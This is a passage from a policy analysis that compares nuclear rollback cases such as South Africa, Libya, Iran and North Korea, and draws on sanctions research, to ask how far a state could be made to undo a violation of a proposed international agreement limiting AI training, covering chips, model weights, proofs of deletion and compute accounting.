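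Defenders of the withdrawal point to the deal's time limits, which are a strong argument that the deal postponed the problem. The cap on centrifuges was due to expire in January 2026, after which Iran could have installed more and better machines. President Obama said in April 2015 that breakout times might shrink almost to zero by the deal's last years. But the time limits do not explain why Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent almost ten years before the limit on enrichment levels was due to end. The United States could also have sought an extension while the limits still held.

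Some defenders add that the pressure was too short or too weak. The United States enforced its sanctions on all buyers of Iranian oil for less than two years before Trump left office, and Iran may have decided to wait for a new president. Iran made most of its 60 percent uranium while its oil sales were recovering. But its parliament passed the law requiring 20 percent enrichment in December 2020, when sanctions were still near their heaviest, and Iran began that enrichment before Biden took office.

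Since February 2026 Iran has endured bombing, the death of its supreme leader and a naval blockade, and it has not handed over its uranium. It is therefore hard to argue that the pressure was too weak, although a longer blockade might still succeed. The war was also a poor test of whether pressure works when the target expects relief, because Trump had called for the government's overthrow. Iran came closest to a nuclear concession in June, when it accepted that its highly enriched uranium would be diluted. By then the United States had combined heavy pressure with early relief, but Iran was also blocking much of the world's oil supply, so American pressure may not have been the main reason for the agreement.

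## What separated the reversals from the failures

Iran gave up nearly all its enriched uranium under sanctions by January 2016, then built a far larger stock under heavier pressure after 2018, so the amount of pressure cannot have decided the outcome. Statistics on nuclear weapons programs worldwide give some idea of how often pressure works and against whom. Comparing South Africa, Libya, Iran and North Korea can suggest why it worked in some places, though four countries are too few to prove much.

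### The programs nobody started

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions have mostly failed to stop nuclear weapons programs already under way but have kept other states from starting one. This success is easy to miss because states deterred by the threat of sanctions are never sanctioned.

Miller studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and compiled a new list of cases in which the United States imposed sanctions over nuclear weapons. His main variable is dependence on the United States, which he defines in later work as trade, economic and military aid, and American troops in the country. The important year is 1976, around when Congress began passing laws that threatened to cut off states pursuing the bomb. If the threat of sanctions deterred states, dependent ones should have become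 less likely to start programs once those laws made the threat credible.

Nicholas Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) reports that economic pressure deterred countries from starting weapons programs, and that this explains most of the worldwide decline in new programs. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programs between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had begun one since.

Sanctions did much worse against programs that had already begun. In a roundtable on Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Matthew Fuhrmann notes that by Miller's count sanctions stopped only 3 of 22 programs under way, or about 14 percent (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable XI-9*). With so few cases, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 3 and 35 percent, even if they were a random sample.

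A made-up example shows how the two findings fit together. Suppose twenty governments want a bomb. Ten depend heavily on the United States and ten hardly at all. The United States threatens sanctions against anyone who starts a program. Eight of the dependent governments decide not to risk it. The other two think the threat is a bluff and start programs, as do all ten of the less dependent governments. The United States then imposes sanctions on all twelve, and only the two dependent governments give up their programs.

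| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted a bomb | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Never started, because of the threat | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Started and faced sanctions | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Gave up under sanctions | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Imposed sanctions succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts, or 17 percent, but the American policy overall kept 10 of the 20 governments, or 50 percent, from getting a bomb. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the states that end up under sanctions are mostly the ones that won't yield to them. Fuhrmann compares it to counting speeding tickets, which leaves out the drivers who slowed down to avoid one.

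The eight governments that never started had nothing to dismantle, so they are no evidence that sanctions can reverse a program. The 17 percent average is also misleading, because sanctions in the example worked on all the dependent states and none of the others. A government considering sanctions would do better to find out whether its target is dependent than to rely on the average.

According to the roundtable, Miller expects imposed sanctions to work in two situations. One is when the target thought sanctions would never come, as with South Korea and Taiwan, which began their programs before Congress passed its sanctions laws. The other is when sanctions hurt more than the target expected. Miller puts Iraq and, for a time, Iran in this group because they faced broad international sanctions instead of only American ones.

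A state with a finished bomb has usually lived with sanctions for years, so new ones are less likely to surprise it. North Korea may be an exception, since the export bans of 2016 and 2017 were far harsher than any earlier UN sanctions against it. Kim Jong-un entered negotiations afterward but kept his weapons.

### What the reviewers disputed

Fuhrmann points out in the roundtable that the NPT came into force in 1970, so Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may partly measure the effect of the treaty rather than of American law. Miller replies that treaty membership and dependence on the United States each lowered the odds of pursuing a bomb when he tested them together. He adds that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programs between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone was not enough to prevent new programs.

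Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, raises the same problem about export controls, which the main supplier countries began coordinating in the mid-1970s. Miller answers, fairly convincingly, that export controls should have held back all kinds of states, but after the late 1970s only countries firmly aligned with the United States stopped starting programs.

Macdonald also says that Miller has little direct evidence of what the target governments were thinking, and often infers from their compliance that they believed the threat. A government might believe a threat and still defy it for domestic reasons, or because it hopes to hide the program. Miller concedes this. Without more direct evidence, it is unclear whether the governments that gave up their programs did so out of fear of sanctions.

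Jayita Sarkar doubts that American policy was as consistent as Miller suggests. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, so it gave Pakistan military aid and ignored its nuclear program. Pakistan got its bomb even though it depended on American aid. President Carter also waived restrictions to keep sending reactor fuel to India. Miller is right that the United States still opposed new nuclear states far more actively than before 1964, but the Pakistani case shows that a coercer may stop enforcing its threat when it needs something else from the target.

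Andrew Coe reads Miller as saying that rewards work less well than sanctions, and he disagrees. He argues that rewards should work under the same conditions as sanctions, provided they are large enough and the target believes they depend on its behavior. He thinks American offers to France and Pakistan failed because both expected the benefits whether or not they gave up the bomb. Miller says he never made a general claim against rewards and thinks they mattered in Iran. Pauly makes a similar argument to Coe's about punishment, that the target must believe it depends on its behavior.

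### Other success rates

Pauly cites estimates that American threats of all kinds have worked 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. A broader estimate is that stronger states succeed 36 percent of the time when they try to make others act. He also counts at least 21 times that states have threatened sanctions or force over nuclear weapons, but he gives no success rate for those.

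Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, counts each country in each year from 1945 to 2012 as a separate case and checks whether the country reduced its enrichment and reprocessing plants the year after facing a given policy. Reductions followed in 13 of 208 cases with nuclear sanctions and 61 of 668 cases without them.

| What the figure counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| American threats on any subject (Pauly) | 18, 29 or 31 percent |
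| Threats by stronger states on any subject (Pauly) | 36 percent |
| Sanctions on nuclear programs under way (Miller) | 14 percent |
| Country-years with nuclear sanctions, followed by a cut in plants (Petrovics) | 6.25 percent |
| Country-years without nuclear sanctions, followed by a cut in plants (Petrovics) | 9.13 percent |

These figures are not directly comparable. Miller counts a program that ends after twenty years under sanctions as one success, while Petrovics counts it as one success and nineteen failures.

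Once Petrovics controls for other policies and the period, nuclear sanctions have no clear effect on rollback in either direction, so the lower rate under sanctions doesn't show that they backfired. Her margin of error ranges from sanctions cutting the odds of rollback almost in half to tripling them. She also tests for changes only one year later, which she acknowledges would miss sanctions that take longer to work.

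Cooperation did better in her analysis. Agreements to help a country with civilian nuclear power were associated with about 80 percent higher odds of rollback. She estimates that combining such help with security promises and diplomacy would have raised the odds by more than 40 percent for Iran in 2005 and by 25 percent for North Korea. These estimates are doubtful because supplier states tend to sign nuclear agreements with friendly governments, and Iran and North Korea might not have responded as those governments did. Military clashes were also associated with much higher odds of rollback, but they were associated with higher odds that the target would expand its program as well.

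Petrovics's definition of rollback is even broader than Pauly's. Her appendix lists 103 country-years of rollback, and 58 of these are for the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which closed plants but kept their arsenals. Although her main tests don't include all of these, her results are better evidence about why states close plants than about why they give up bombs.

In *Delaying Doomsday*, Mehta (2020) attributes Iran's 2015 decision to the rewards on offer and Rouhani's election. More generally, Mehta argues that rewards and sanctions can persuade states to reverse their programs, especially while military force remains possible. The Libyan talks of 2003 fit this description. So does the North Korean crisis of 1994, when the United States considered bombing and then offered reactors and oil, but North Korea only froze its program. Mehta's book examines countries that stopped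 before they had a bomb, so it too is more useful for understanding unfinished programs.

### The four countries compared

Iran appears twice in the table because its behavior changed so much after 2018. Several entries are judgments, especially those on the program's security value and on whether the government believed sanctions relief would come.

| | South Africa, 1989–91 | Libya, 2003 | Iran, 2013–16 | Iran, since 2018 | North Korea, 2018–19 |
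|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Dismantled all its bombs | Gave up the program | Accepted limits | Exceeded the limits | Kept its weapons |
| Stage reached | Six bombs | Equipment, no enrichment | Enrichment up to 20 percent | Enrichment up to 60 percent | Tested bombs and long-range missiles |
| Security value of the weapon | Falling | Uncertain | Moderate | Rising after attacks | Very high |
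| Dependence on the coercers | High, for trade and credit | Moderate, for oil technology | High, for oil sales and banking | Lower, as China bought its oil | Very low |
| Protection by a great power | None | None | Weak | Some, from China and Russia | Strong, from China |
| Size of the demand | All weapons | All programs | Limits on enrichment | At first, no enrichment and changes to missile and regional policy | All weapons and plants |
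| Belief in relief | Low until apartheid began to end | Fairly high by December | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Change of leadership | Yes | No | New president, same supreme leader | Yes, by killing in 2026 | No |
| Ability to verify | Good, but slow | Good for equipment, poor for documents | Good at declared sites | Poor, and worse since 2025 | Poor |

How far a program had advanced is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether it was reversed. South Africa had gone further than Libya or Iran and gave up more than either, but North Korea went further still and has not given up a single bomb. The purpose of the weapons better explains the difference between South Africa and North Korea. South Africa's were meant to counter a threat that was fading by late 1989, while North Korea's are meant to deter the United States, which still has troops in South Korea.

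The claim that a state gave up its weapons because it didn't need them much is circular if the only evidence is that it gave them up. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018) makes the same criticism of theories that explain the spread of nuclear weapons by a state's determination. The argument is safer for South Africa, because the ceasefire in Angola was publicly visible and came before the decision to disarm. There is no comparable evidence for Libya. Gaddafi was still paying for centrifuges two years before he gave them up, and the threat from the United States grew in between.

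Dependence on the countries applying pressure helps explain why Libya and Iran wanted deals and why North Korea could do without one. But South Africa lost much of its foreign credit in 1985 and kept building bombs for four more years, and Iran lost more than half its oil exports after 2018 and enriched more uranium. Dependence made the sanctions painful, but it didn't give either government a reason to comply, because neither could have ended the worst of the sanctions with any nuclear concession it had reason to consider.

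None of the governments that made major concessions had a great power willing to shield it at the time, whereas North Korea did. Miller and Narang find it hard to imagine North Korea getting the bomb without Soviet and then Chinese protection. They note that China greatly increased its trade with the country between 2006 and 2014, after UN sanctions had begun. Iran's experience is consistent with this, since Russia and China voted for the UN sanctions that preceded the 2015 deal and refused to recognize them when they returned in 2025. Still, isolation is not enough to make a state give in, since South Africa built most of its bombs in the 1980s, when it had no protector.

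A smaller demand seems to have helped in Iran, where the United States dropped its insistence on ending enrichment. The other cases are evidence against a general rule. South Africa and Libya gave up their whole programs, while North Korea broke the modest agreement of 2012 within weeks. The size of a demand probably matters only relative to how much the government values what it would lose. De Klerk, for example, lost little by ending South Africa's program because he already wanted to be rid of it.

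Of the conditions a coercer can control, the one best supported by the evidence is the target's belief that concessions will bring relief from economic pressure. Libya and Iran made their largest concessions after the United States had worked hard to reassure them, and Iran moved away from the deal's limits after the United States broke its side of the agreement. The exceptions are South Africa in 1989 and Iran in 2003, which both made concessions without much assurance of relief.

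Miller argues in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) that American conduct toward Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran has made promises of sanctions relief less believable. He suggests, among other things, consulting Congress more closely on deals, putting nuclear issues ahead of other disputes and using government export credits to speed up relief. The damage did not prevent every later deal, though. Libya agreed to one nine months after the United States invaded Iraq, and Iran did so less than four years after Gaddafi's death.

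New leaders were important in South Africa and helpful in Iran in 2013, but Gaddafi had ruled Libya for 34 years when he gave up his program. North Korea's Kim Jong Il completed the 1994 freeze agreement after his father died during the negotiations. His own successor, Kim Jong Un, took over in 2011 and expanded the arsenal. The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran has still not handed over its uranium. A change of leader seems to help only when the successor wants a different relationship with the outside world, and foreign governments have little control over that.

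Verification went best in the countries that had decided to cooperate, so successful verification is partly a result of the decision to disarm. South Africa opened its records only after dismantling its bombs, while North Korea, which kept its weapons, refused to allow sampling. But the prospect of verification can also affect the decision, because a government that doubts it could ever prove it had disarmed has less reason to do so.

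### Taiwan

Taiwan is a useful check on the claim that states give up only weapons they don't need. It began working toward a bomb soon after China, its main rival, tested one in 1964. China had nuclear weapons and claimed Taiwan's territory, so Taiwan had at least as strong a motive to build them as South Africa ever had.

Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons, trade and fuel for its nuclear power stations. In 1976 and 1977 the United States made it promise to stop work on separating plutonium. Taiwan later resumed the work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist in the program who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium, and Taiwan did so that year.

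Miller uses Taiwan to show that sanctions can stop a program under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of being punished. The case supports him on dependence, and it also shows why a threatened state might give up a weapons program it still values. Taiwan needed American protection more than it needed an unfinished bomb, and pursuing the bomb put that protection at risk. North Korea has no such reason to comply, because it fears the United States, which is demanding that it give up its weapons.

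The case is weaker evidence for some of Miller's other claims. Macdonald suggests in the roundtable that Taiwan may have believed the early American threats but expected the United States to abandon it whatever it did. That fear would have been reasonable, since the United States moved its embassy from Taipei to Beijing in 1979 and its defense treaty with Taiwan ended the next year. Taiwan's president also died within days of Chang's flight, so a new leader was in charge when the program closed. The first attempt to stop the program had not lasted, despite Taiwan's dependence, and the United States succeeded in 1988 because it had a source inside the program.

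### Iraq

Iraq shows what can happen when a state disarms and its enemies don't believe it. The UN banned nearly all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq lost the war that followed, and in April 1991 the Security Council decided that it would lift the ban on Iraqi exports only if Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors destroyed much of what they found. That summer Iraq also secretly destroyed many weapons itself, and kept too few records to prove it later.

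Iraq had lied about its programs as well. In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run them, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted to much more than it had before. The admissions only deepened suspicion, as in the cheater's dilemma. American officials also said that disarmament might not be enough. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and the next year Congress made removing Saddam official American policy. Inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for nearly four years.

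In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later found no nuclear program and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. CNAS lists Iraq first among the cases in which the United States punished an adversary that had limited its weapons programs.

South Africa, like Iraq, had disarmed in secret, but the IAEA accepted its account, partly because its plant records and uranium survived. De Klerk had also changed the country's politics and invited scrutiny, while Saddam had spent years deceiving inspectors and seemed to want Iran to think he might still have weapons. The United States had no wish to overthrow de Klerk, but it had decided to remove Saddam's government, and the nuclear inspectors' findings on Iraq in 2003, though correct, could not prevent that.

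Iraq is weak evidence that sanctions alone can force a state to disarm, because it had just lost a war and inspectors did much of the dismantling. The case does support the view that relief matters, since Saddam cooperated less as sanctions relief came to seem less likely. Yet he did not restart the nuclear program, so sanctions may have helped prevent its revival even after they stopped working as a bargaining tool.

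### Too many causes for so few cases

Even with a careful reading of the history, there are too few cases to separate the effects of the eight conditions in the comparison. If each condition were either present or absent, there would be 256 possible combinations. The table has five columns, two of which describe the same country, and adding Taiwan and Iraq brings the total to seven.

The conditions also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. North Korea had finished weapons, a strong motive to keep them, little dependence on its opponents and China's support. Any of these might have been enough to make it refuse to disarm, and we can't observe what it would have done without China. In Iran, the toughest sanctions, the American offer on enrichment and a new president all arrived within about two years. In South Africa, the end of the Angolan war and the change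 of president were even closer together.

It is also easier to explain outcomes afterward than to predict them. Miller and Narang point out that under most theories North Korea was unlikely to build a bomb, because it was poor, badly governed and under threat of attack. Yet it was one of the ten states that succeeded, out of about thirty that started nuclear weapons programs. They conclude that scholars should be more modest about prediction.

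The most serious limit is that neither South Africa nor Libya gave up a weapon its government still considered vital to survival. De Klerk no longer thought his country needed the bomb, and Gaddafi surrendered equipment that had never enriched any uranium. Of the four governments, only North Korea's had such a weapon when it came under the heaviest sanctions, and it did not give the weapon up.

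## What would have to be undone after an AI violation

South Africa, Libya and Iran gave up bombs, equipment or uranium, and inspectors could count most of it. If a state trained a forbidden AI system, inspectors could count only some of what it held. Any such violation is still hypothetical, but one group of researchers has drafted an agreement detailed enough to work out what a violator would have and how much of it other states could take away.

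### Breaking the 2025 draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to make it safe.

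An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training sets those numbers through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training rather than the model's abilities.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
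|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from inspectors on site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of models older than the agreement | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Owning a cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s, AI chips from the American company Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have to run for two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a banned training run would be impractical on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

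The draft would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is a low limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit, and the draft would let people keep running them, so a new model just over it might add little to what the world already has. For a case worth reversing, suppose a state secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit, and the model can do much of the work of AI researchers. Other states find out only after the training has finished.

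No article in the draft requires anyone to delete a finished model. A state that discovers a banned training run must report and halt it, and the coalition can make a violator give up hardware. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft to prevent dangerous training, but they acknowledge that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control how people run it.

### What the violator has

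| | Can others remove it? | Can they check? | How fast could it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Yes | Well for large sites, poorly for small clusters | A decade or more without foreign chips or chip factories |
| Model weights | Only the copies they know about | No | At once from a hidden copy, otherwise by training again |
| Training methods | No | No | They never left |
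| Skilled people | No, but they can take other jobs | Partly, through interviews | They keep their skills |
| Research the model has produced | No | No | At once from a hidden copy |

Chips are the easiest part to deal with. Inspectors can count them, ship them abroad, watch workers destroy them or confirm that they are switched off. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s or their equivalent would be hard to hide because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which adds to the uncertainty.

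A state that lost its chips would struggle to make new ones. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Buying or smuggling chips would be quicker, so removing a violator's chips helps only if suppliers keep it from getting more.

If the state kept its chips and deleted only the model, it could train the model again in the time shown in the table. The times for 10²⁴ operations come from the draft, and those for 10²⁶ are a hundred times longer.

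| H100-equivalent chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |

Deleting the model without removing the chips would therefore set a large violator back by only weeks or months, and these times would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After two years of such progress, 1,000 chips could reproduce the model in about 130 days instead of 3.2 years. The draft bans such research, but a state that had already broken the agreement might continue it.

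Few people could do that research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think that only some hundreds are critical. Inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, set a precedent by keeping former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. Such programs limit what people do with their knowledge but do not remove it.

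The model's own research would be harder to deal with. In the weeks before anyone discovered it, the model might have found better training methods or designed better chips. The results would be text and code, which are as easy to copy as the model itself. Inspectors in Libya faced a small version of this problem when they sealed the warhead documents they found but could not secure other copies. Even a violator that had deleted its model might still have instructions for building a better one with fewer chips. The longer the model had been running, the more such results there would be.

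### Why nobody can prove a deletion

In the nuclear cases, a state that wanted to prove it had disarmed could at least hand something over. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a state with a dangerous model might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy, even if it had.

A trained model is easy to hide because the weights of even the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies, since developers run copies of the weights on different hardware and repeatedly save the model's state. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so a state that kept one copy could use it without a large data center.

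The draft's own figures support the last point. The largest cluster it leaves unmonitored has 16 chips with 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a one-terabyte model would just fit. The 16-chip limit works well against training because training on so few chips is very slow, but 16 chips are enough to run an existing model.

Barnett points out that even with secure records of the training, a developer might get a copy of the weights out of protected hardware, and would find this much easier than an outside thief would. The usual danger is theft from the owner, but after a violation inspectors would have to worry about the owner itself, which controls the building and employs the staff.

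Barnett also works at MIRI, which favors banning dangerous training, and the claim that nobody can verify a deletion supports that position. But researchers with a different purpose have encountered the same problem. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to prove that a model's owner has made it "unlearn" certain data. The proof shows that the owner carried out the procedure and that later answers come from the altered model. It doesn't cover physical deletion of the old weights, which the paper leaves out of scope as a hard problem that often requires trusted hardware.

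Barnett rates how reversible various developments would be if governments later wanted to restrain AI.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of models that can run without human help; continued progress in training methods; new ways of building AI that need far less computing |
| Difficult | Loss of track of existing chips or new production; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
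| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are judgments, but they fit the inventory above. Political obstacles can disappear when governments change their minds, and outsiders can remove hardware with effort. A trained model and the knowledge of how to make it are in the group that is hardest to undo.

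### Uranium accounts and chip accounts

Uranium is scarce and heavy, and it passes through plants that keep records. In South Africa, inspectors used such records to check the government's declaration.

AI has a partial equivalent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, partly by rerunning some of the declared work, and then determine whether the unexplained chip time would have been enough for a banned run.

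Suppose a site with 10,000 chips can account for 99 percent of its computing time over a year. The missing 1 percent equals 3.65 days of the whole site's work, enough for three runs of 10²⁴ operations at 1.2 days each. The records would have to be extremely good to rule out a run just over the limit, although the same gap would cover only about 3 percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes special hardware to make such records more trustworthy. Inspectors could also match every published model to a recorded training run, but this would not expose a model that its owner kept secret.

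Even perfect accounts of chip use would show only that a state had trained a model, not how many copies it had, because copying a file takes almost no chip time. With uranium, the amount produced limits what a state can be hiding. Inspectors do not know where Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium is, but they know that there were about 441 kilograms of it in June 2025. A state that hid a tenth of its uranium could make at most about a tenth of the bombs, but a state that hid a single copy of a model would keep all of its capabilities and could make more copies.

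Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes another difference. Enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, but AI has no obvious counterpart, since a file leaves no physical residue in a building that once held it.

Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic about AI agreements. The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than that of uranium, and Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, checking limits on large-scale training would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed. This conclusion, however, applies to training that needs thousands of specialized chips. It supports the view that inspectors could catch or deter a violation, but it is much less relevant to cleaning up after one.

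The nuclear record also suggests that inspectors could miss hidden chips. Under the IAEA's older agreements, which concentrated on declared sites, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker finds no known major failure under the later, stronger agreements, though their record is shorter. The agency has depended heavily on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared sites, and AI inspectors probably would too.

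### Controlling the chips that run the model

Other states may not need proof of deletion if they can keep the violator from using the model. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring how a model is used requires knowing about every running copy and applying the intended oversight to each one.

At known data centers, it looks achievable to prevent large training runs while still letting chips run existing models. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run one, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest. Such a group could still answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run.

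That limit would not reveal which model the chips were running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Inspectors would still have to check at random for tampering unless the chips were tamper-proof. Cryptography could also help by proving that a particular model produced an answer. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut the time this takes from minutes to milliseconds. They designed the method for cloud customers who want to be sure they are getting the model they were promised. Inspectors could use something similar to check declared work, but not to find undeclared work.

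Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long various methods would take to develop.

| Method | What it could do after a violation | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Turn up people who know of hidden copies or chips | Under 1 year |
| Automatic checks on what goes into and comes out of a model | Flag forbidden uses of known copies | 1–2 years |
| Security that keeps weights inside one data center | Show where all the copies are | 1–5 years |
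| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | Make known copies less dangerous | 1–5 years |
| Restrictions on nearly all AI chips | Keep those chips from running the model | 2–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart rated only the interviews and whistleblower programs as highly feasible, and the rest as medium. In 2026 Barnett wrote that methods for monitoring chips still had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations before they could withstand an attack by a state. If a violation happened soon, inspectors would have to rely mostly on physical access, and might have to insist that the violator switch off its chips. A shutdown would be easy to check, but it would also deprive the country of harmless AI.

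Keeping the weights inside one data center comes closest to solving the deletion problem, because inspectors would know where every copy had been from the start. The security would have to be in place before training began and be strong enough to stop the state that runs the building from removing a copy. This could work if a state stretched an approved run past its limit while inspectors were watching, but a state that planned to cheat would train its model somewhere else.

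All these methods have trouble with a small hidden cluster. Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model might be prohibitively difficult, because governments would have to find and monitor even clusters of a few chips. That seems right if the goal is to prevent all use of the model. But the number of chips limits how much work the model can do. If each copy needs 16 chips, 50,000 chips could run 3,125 copies at once, while a hidden cluster of 16 could run one. Taking away the large data centers would greatly reduce what the violator could do with the model in its economy, armed forces or research. It would do less to prevent a dangerous task that one copy could finish by itself.

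### A partial reversal

In a hypothetical case, the violator had 50,000 H100-equivalent chips and trained its model on them in about 23 days. Under pressure, it agrees to a settlement. It ships 44,500 chips abroad and keeps 5,000 in one data center, where inspectors make sure they run only approved older models. Officials delete the forbidden model in front of inspectors and declare that no other copy exists. Sales records show that 500 chips are missing. The state says they broke down and were thrown away. Under the draft, they would count as working chips because nobody certified their destruction.

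The inspectors can confirm that 99 percent of the chips have left the country or are under monitoring, but they can't tell which of the last two columns describes the violator's real position.

| | Before the settlement | After, if no copy survives | After, if one copy survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored chips | 50,000 | 500 at most | 500 at most |
| Copies it can run in secret | 3,125 | None | 31 |
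| Time to get the model back in secret | It has the model | 6.4 years | It has the model |
| Position if it expels the inspectors and uses all 5,500 chips | It has the model | Could retrain in 7 months | Could run 343 copies almost at once |

The settlement would be worth having in either case. The violator could secretly run at most 1 percent as many copies of the model as before, and if it had told the truth, it would need years to rebuild the model without being noticed. Better training methods would shorten that time, however. If the number of operations needed fell by a factor of three each year, the 500 missing chips could rebuild the model in under nine months if the work began two years later.

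If the violator had lied, it could use the 31 copies for research, modify the model or give it to an ally. The hidden copy might also stay valuable for a long time, because the agreement would keep other countries from training anything better. Monitoring would have no obvious end date. The IAEA took until 2010 to conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use, but it had a finite amount of material to account for. Inspectors who kept failing to find a file could never say that the search was complete. Interviews and whistleblowers would be their best hope, since someone would have to know where the copy was.

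### If the weights become public

So far we have assumed that only the violator has the model. If it published the weights, or an insider leaked them, its cooperation would matter much less. It could surrender every chip and delete every copy it had, and the model would still be on computers in other countries.

Barnett distinguishes releasing a model's weights publicly from sharing them within a limited group. If only a few people had received them, the authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, although it would be extremely hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy. After thousands of downloads, it could become effectively impossible to prevent people from using the model if it was small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster.

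The draft already accepts this for the open models of 2025. Scher and colleagues think governments can't prevent people from using models whose weights are public, but can prevent large modifications to them by limiting further training to 10²³ operations. That much training would take about ten weeks on 16 H100s. The same rule would protect much less against a model that was already dangerous when released. To contain it, governments would have to find and monitor clusters of 16 or fewer chips worldwide.

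## Which conditions could recur for an AI violation

Nobody could verify that every copy of a forbidden model was gone, so other states could at most bargain for a partial reversal. A government's willingness to agree to one would depend on conditions that also mattered in the nuclear cases. Several of these could hold for a mid-sized state that imports its chips, but few would hold for the United States or China, the two states best placed to train such a model.

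### Dependence on imported chips

A state that buys its AI chips abroad relies on very few suppliers. Barnett points out that even high-bandwidth memory comes from a handful of companies, and that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. Libya's need for American oilfield equipment is the nearest parallel in the nuclear cases, though European firms could partly replace the American suppliers.

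The United States already uses this leverage on countries that have broken no agreement. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, sellers need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the government cited the risk of chips being diverted. The rule also covers data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. This coverage would matter in any embargo, because a state that can't buy chips may still rent computing time on someone else's.

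However, a chip embargo is better at stopping growth than at forcing a surrender. The violator's existing chips would keep working after deliveries stopped, and the model would already be on them. The American controls on China, which began in 2022, had limited effect even on growth. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused its own AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The controls had not kept China far behind, though it might have been closer without them.

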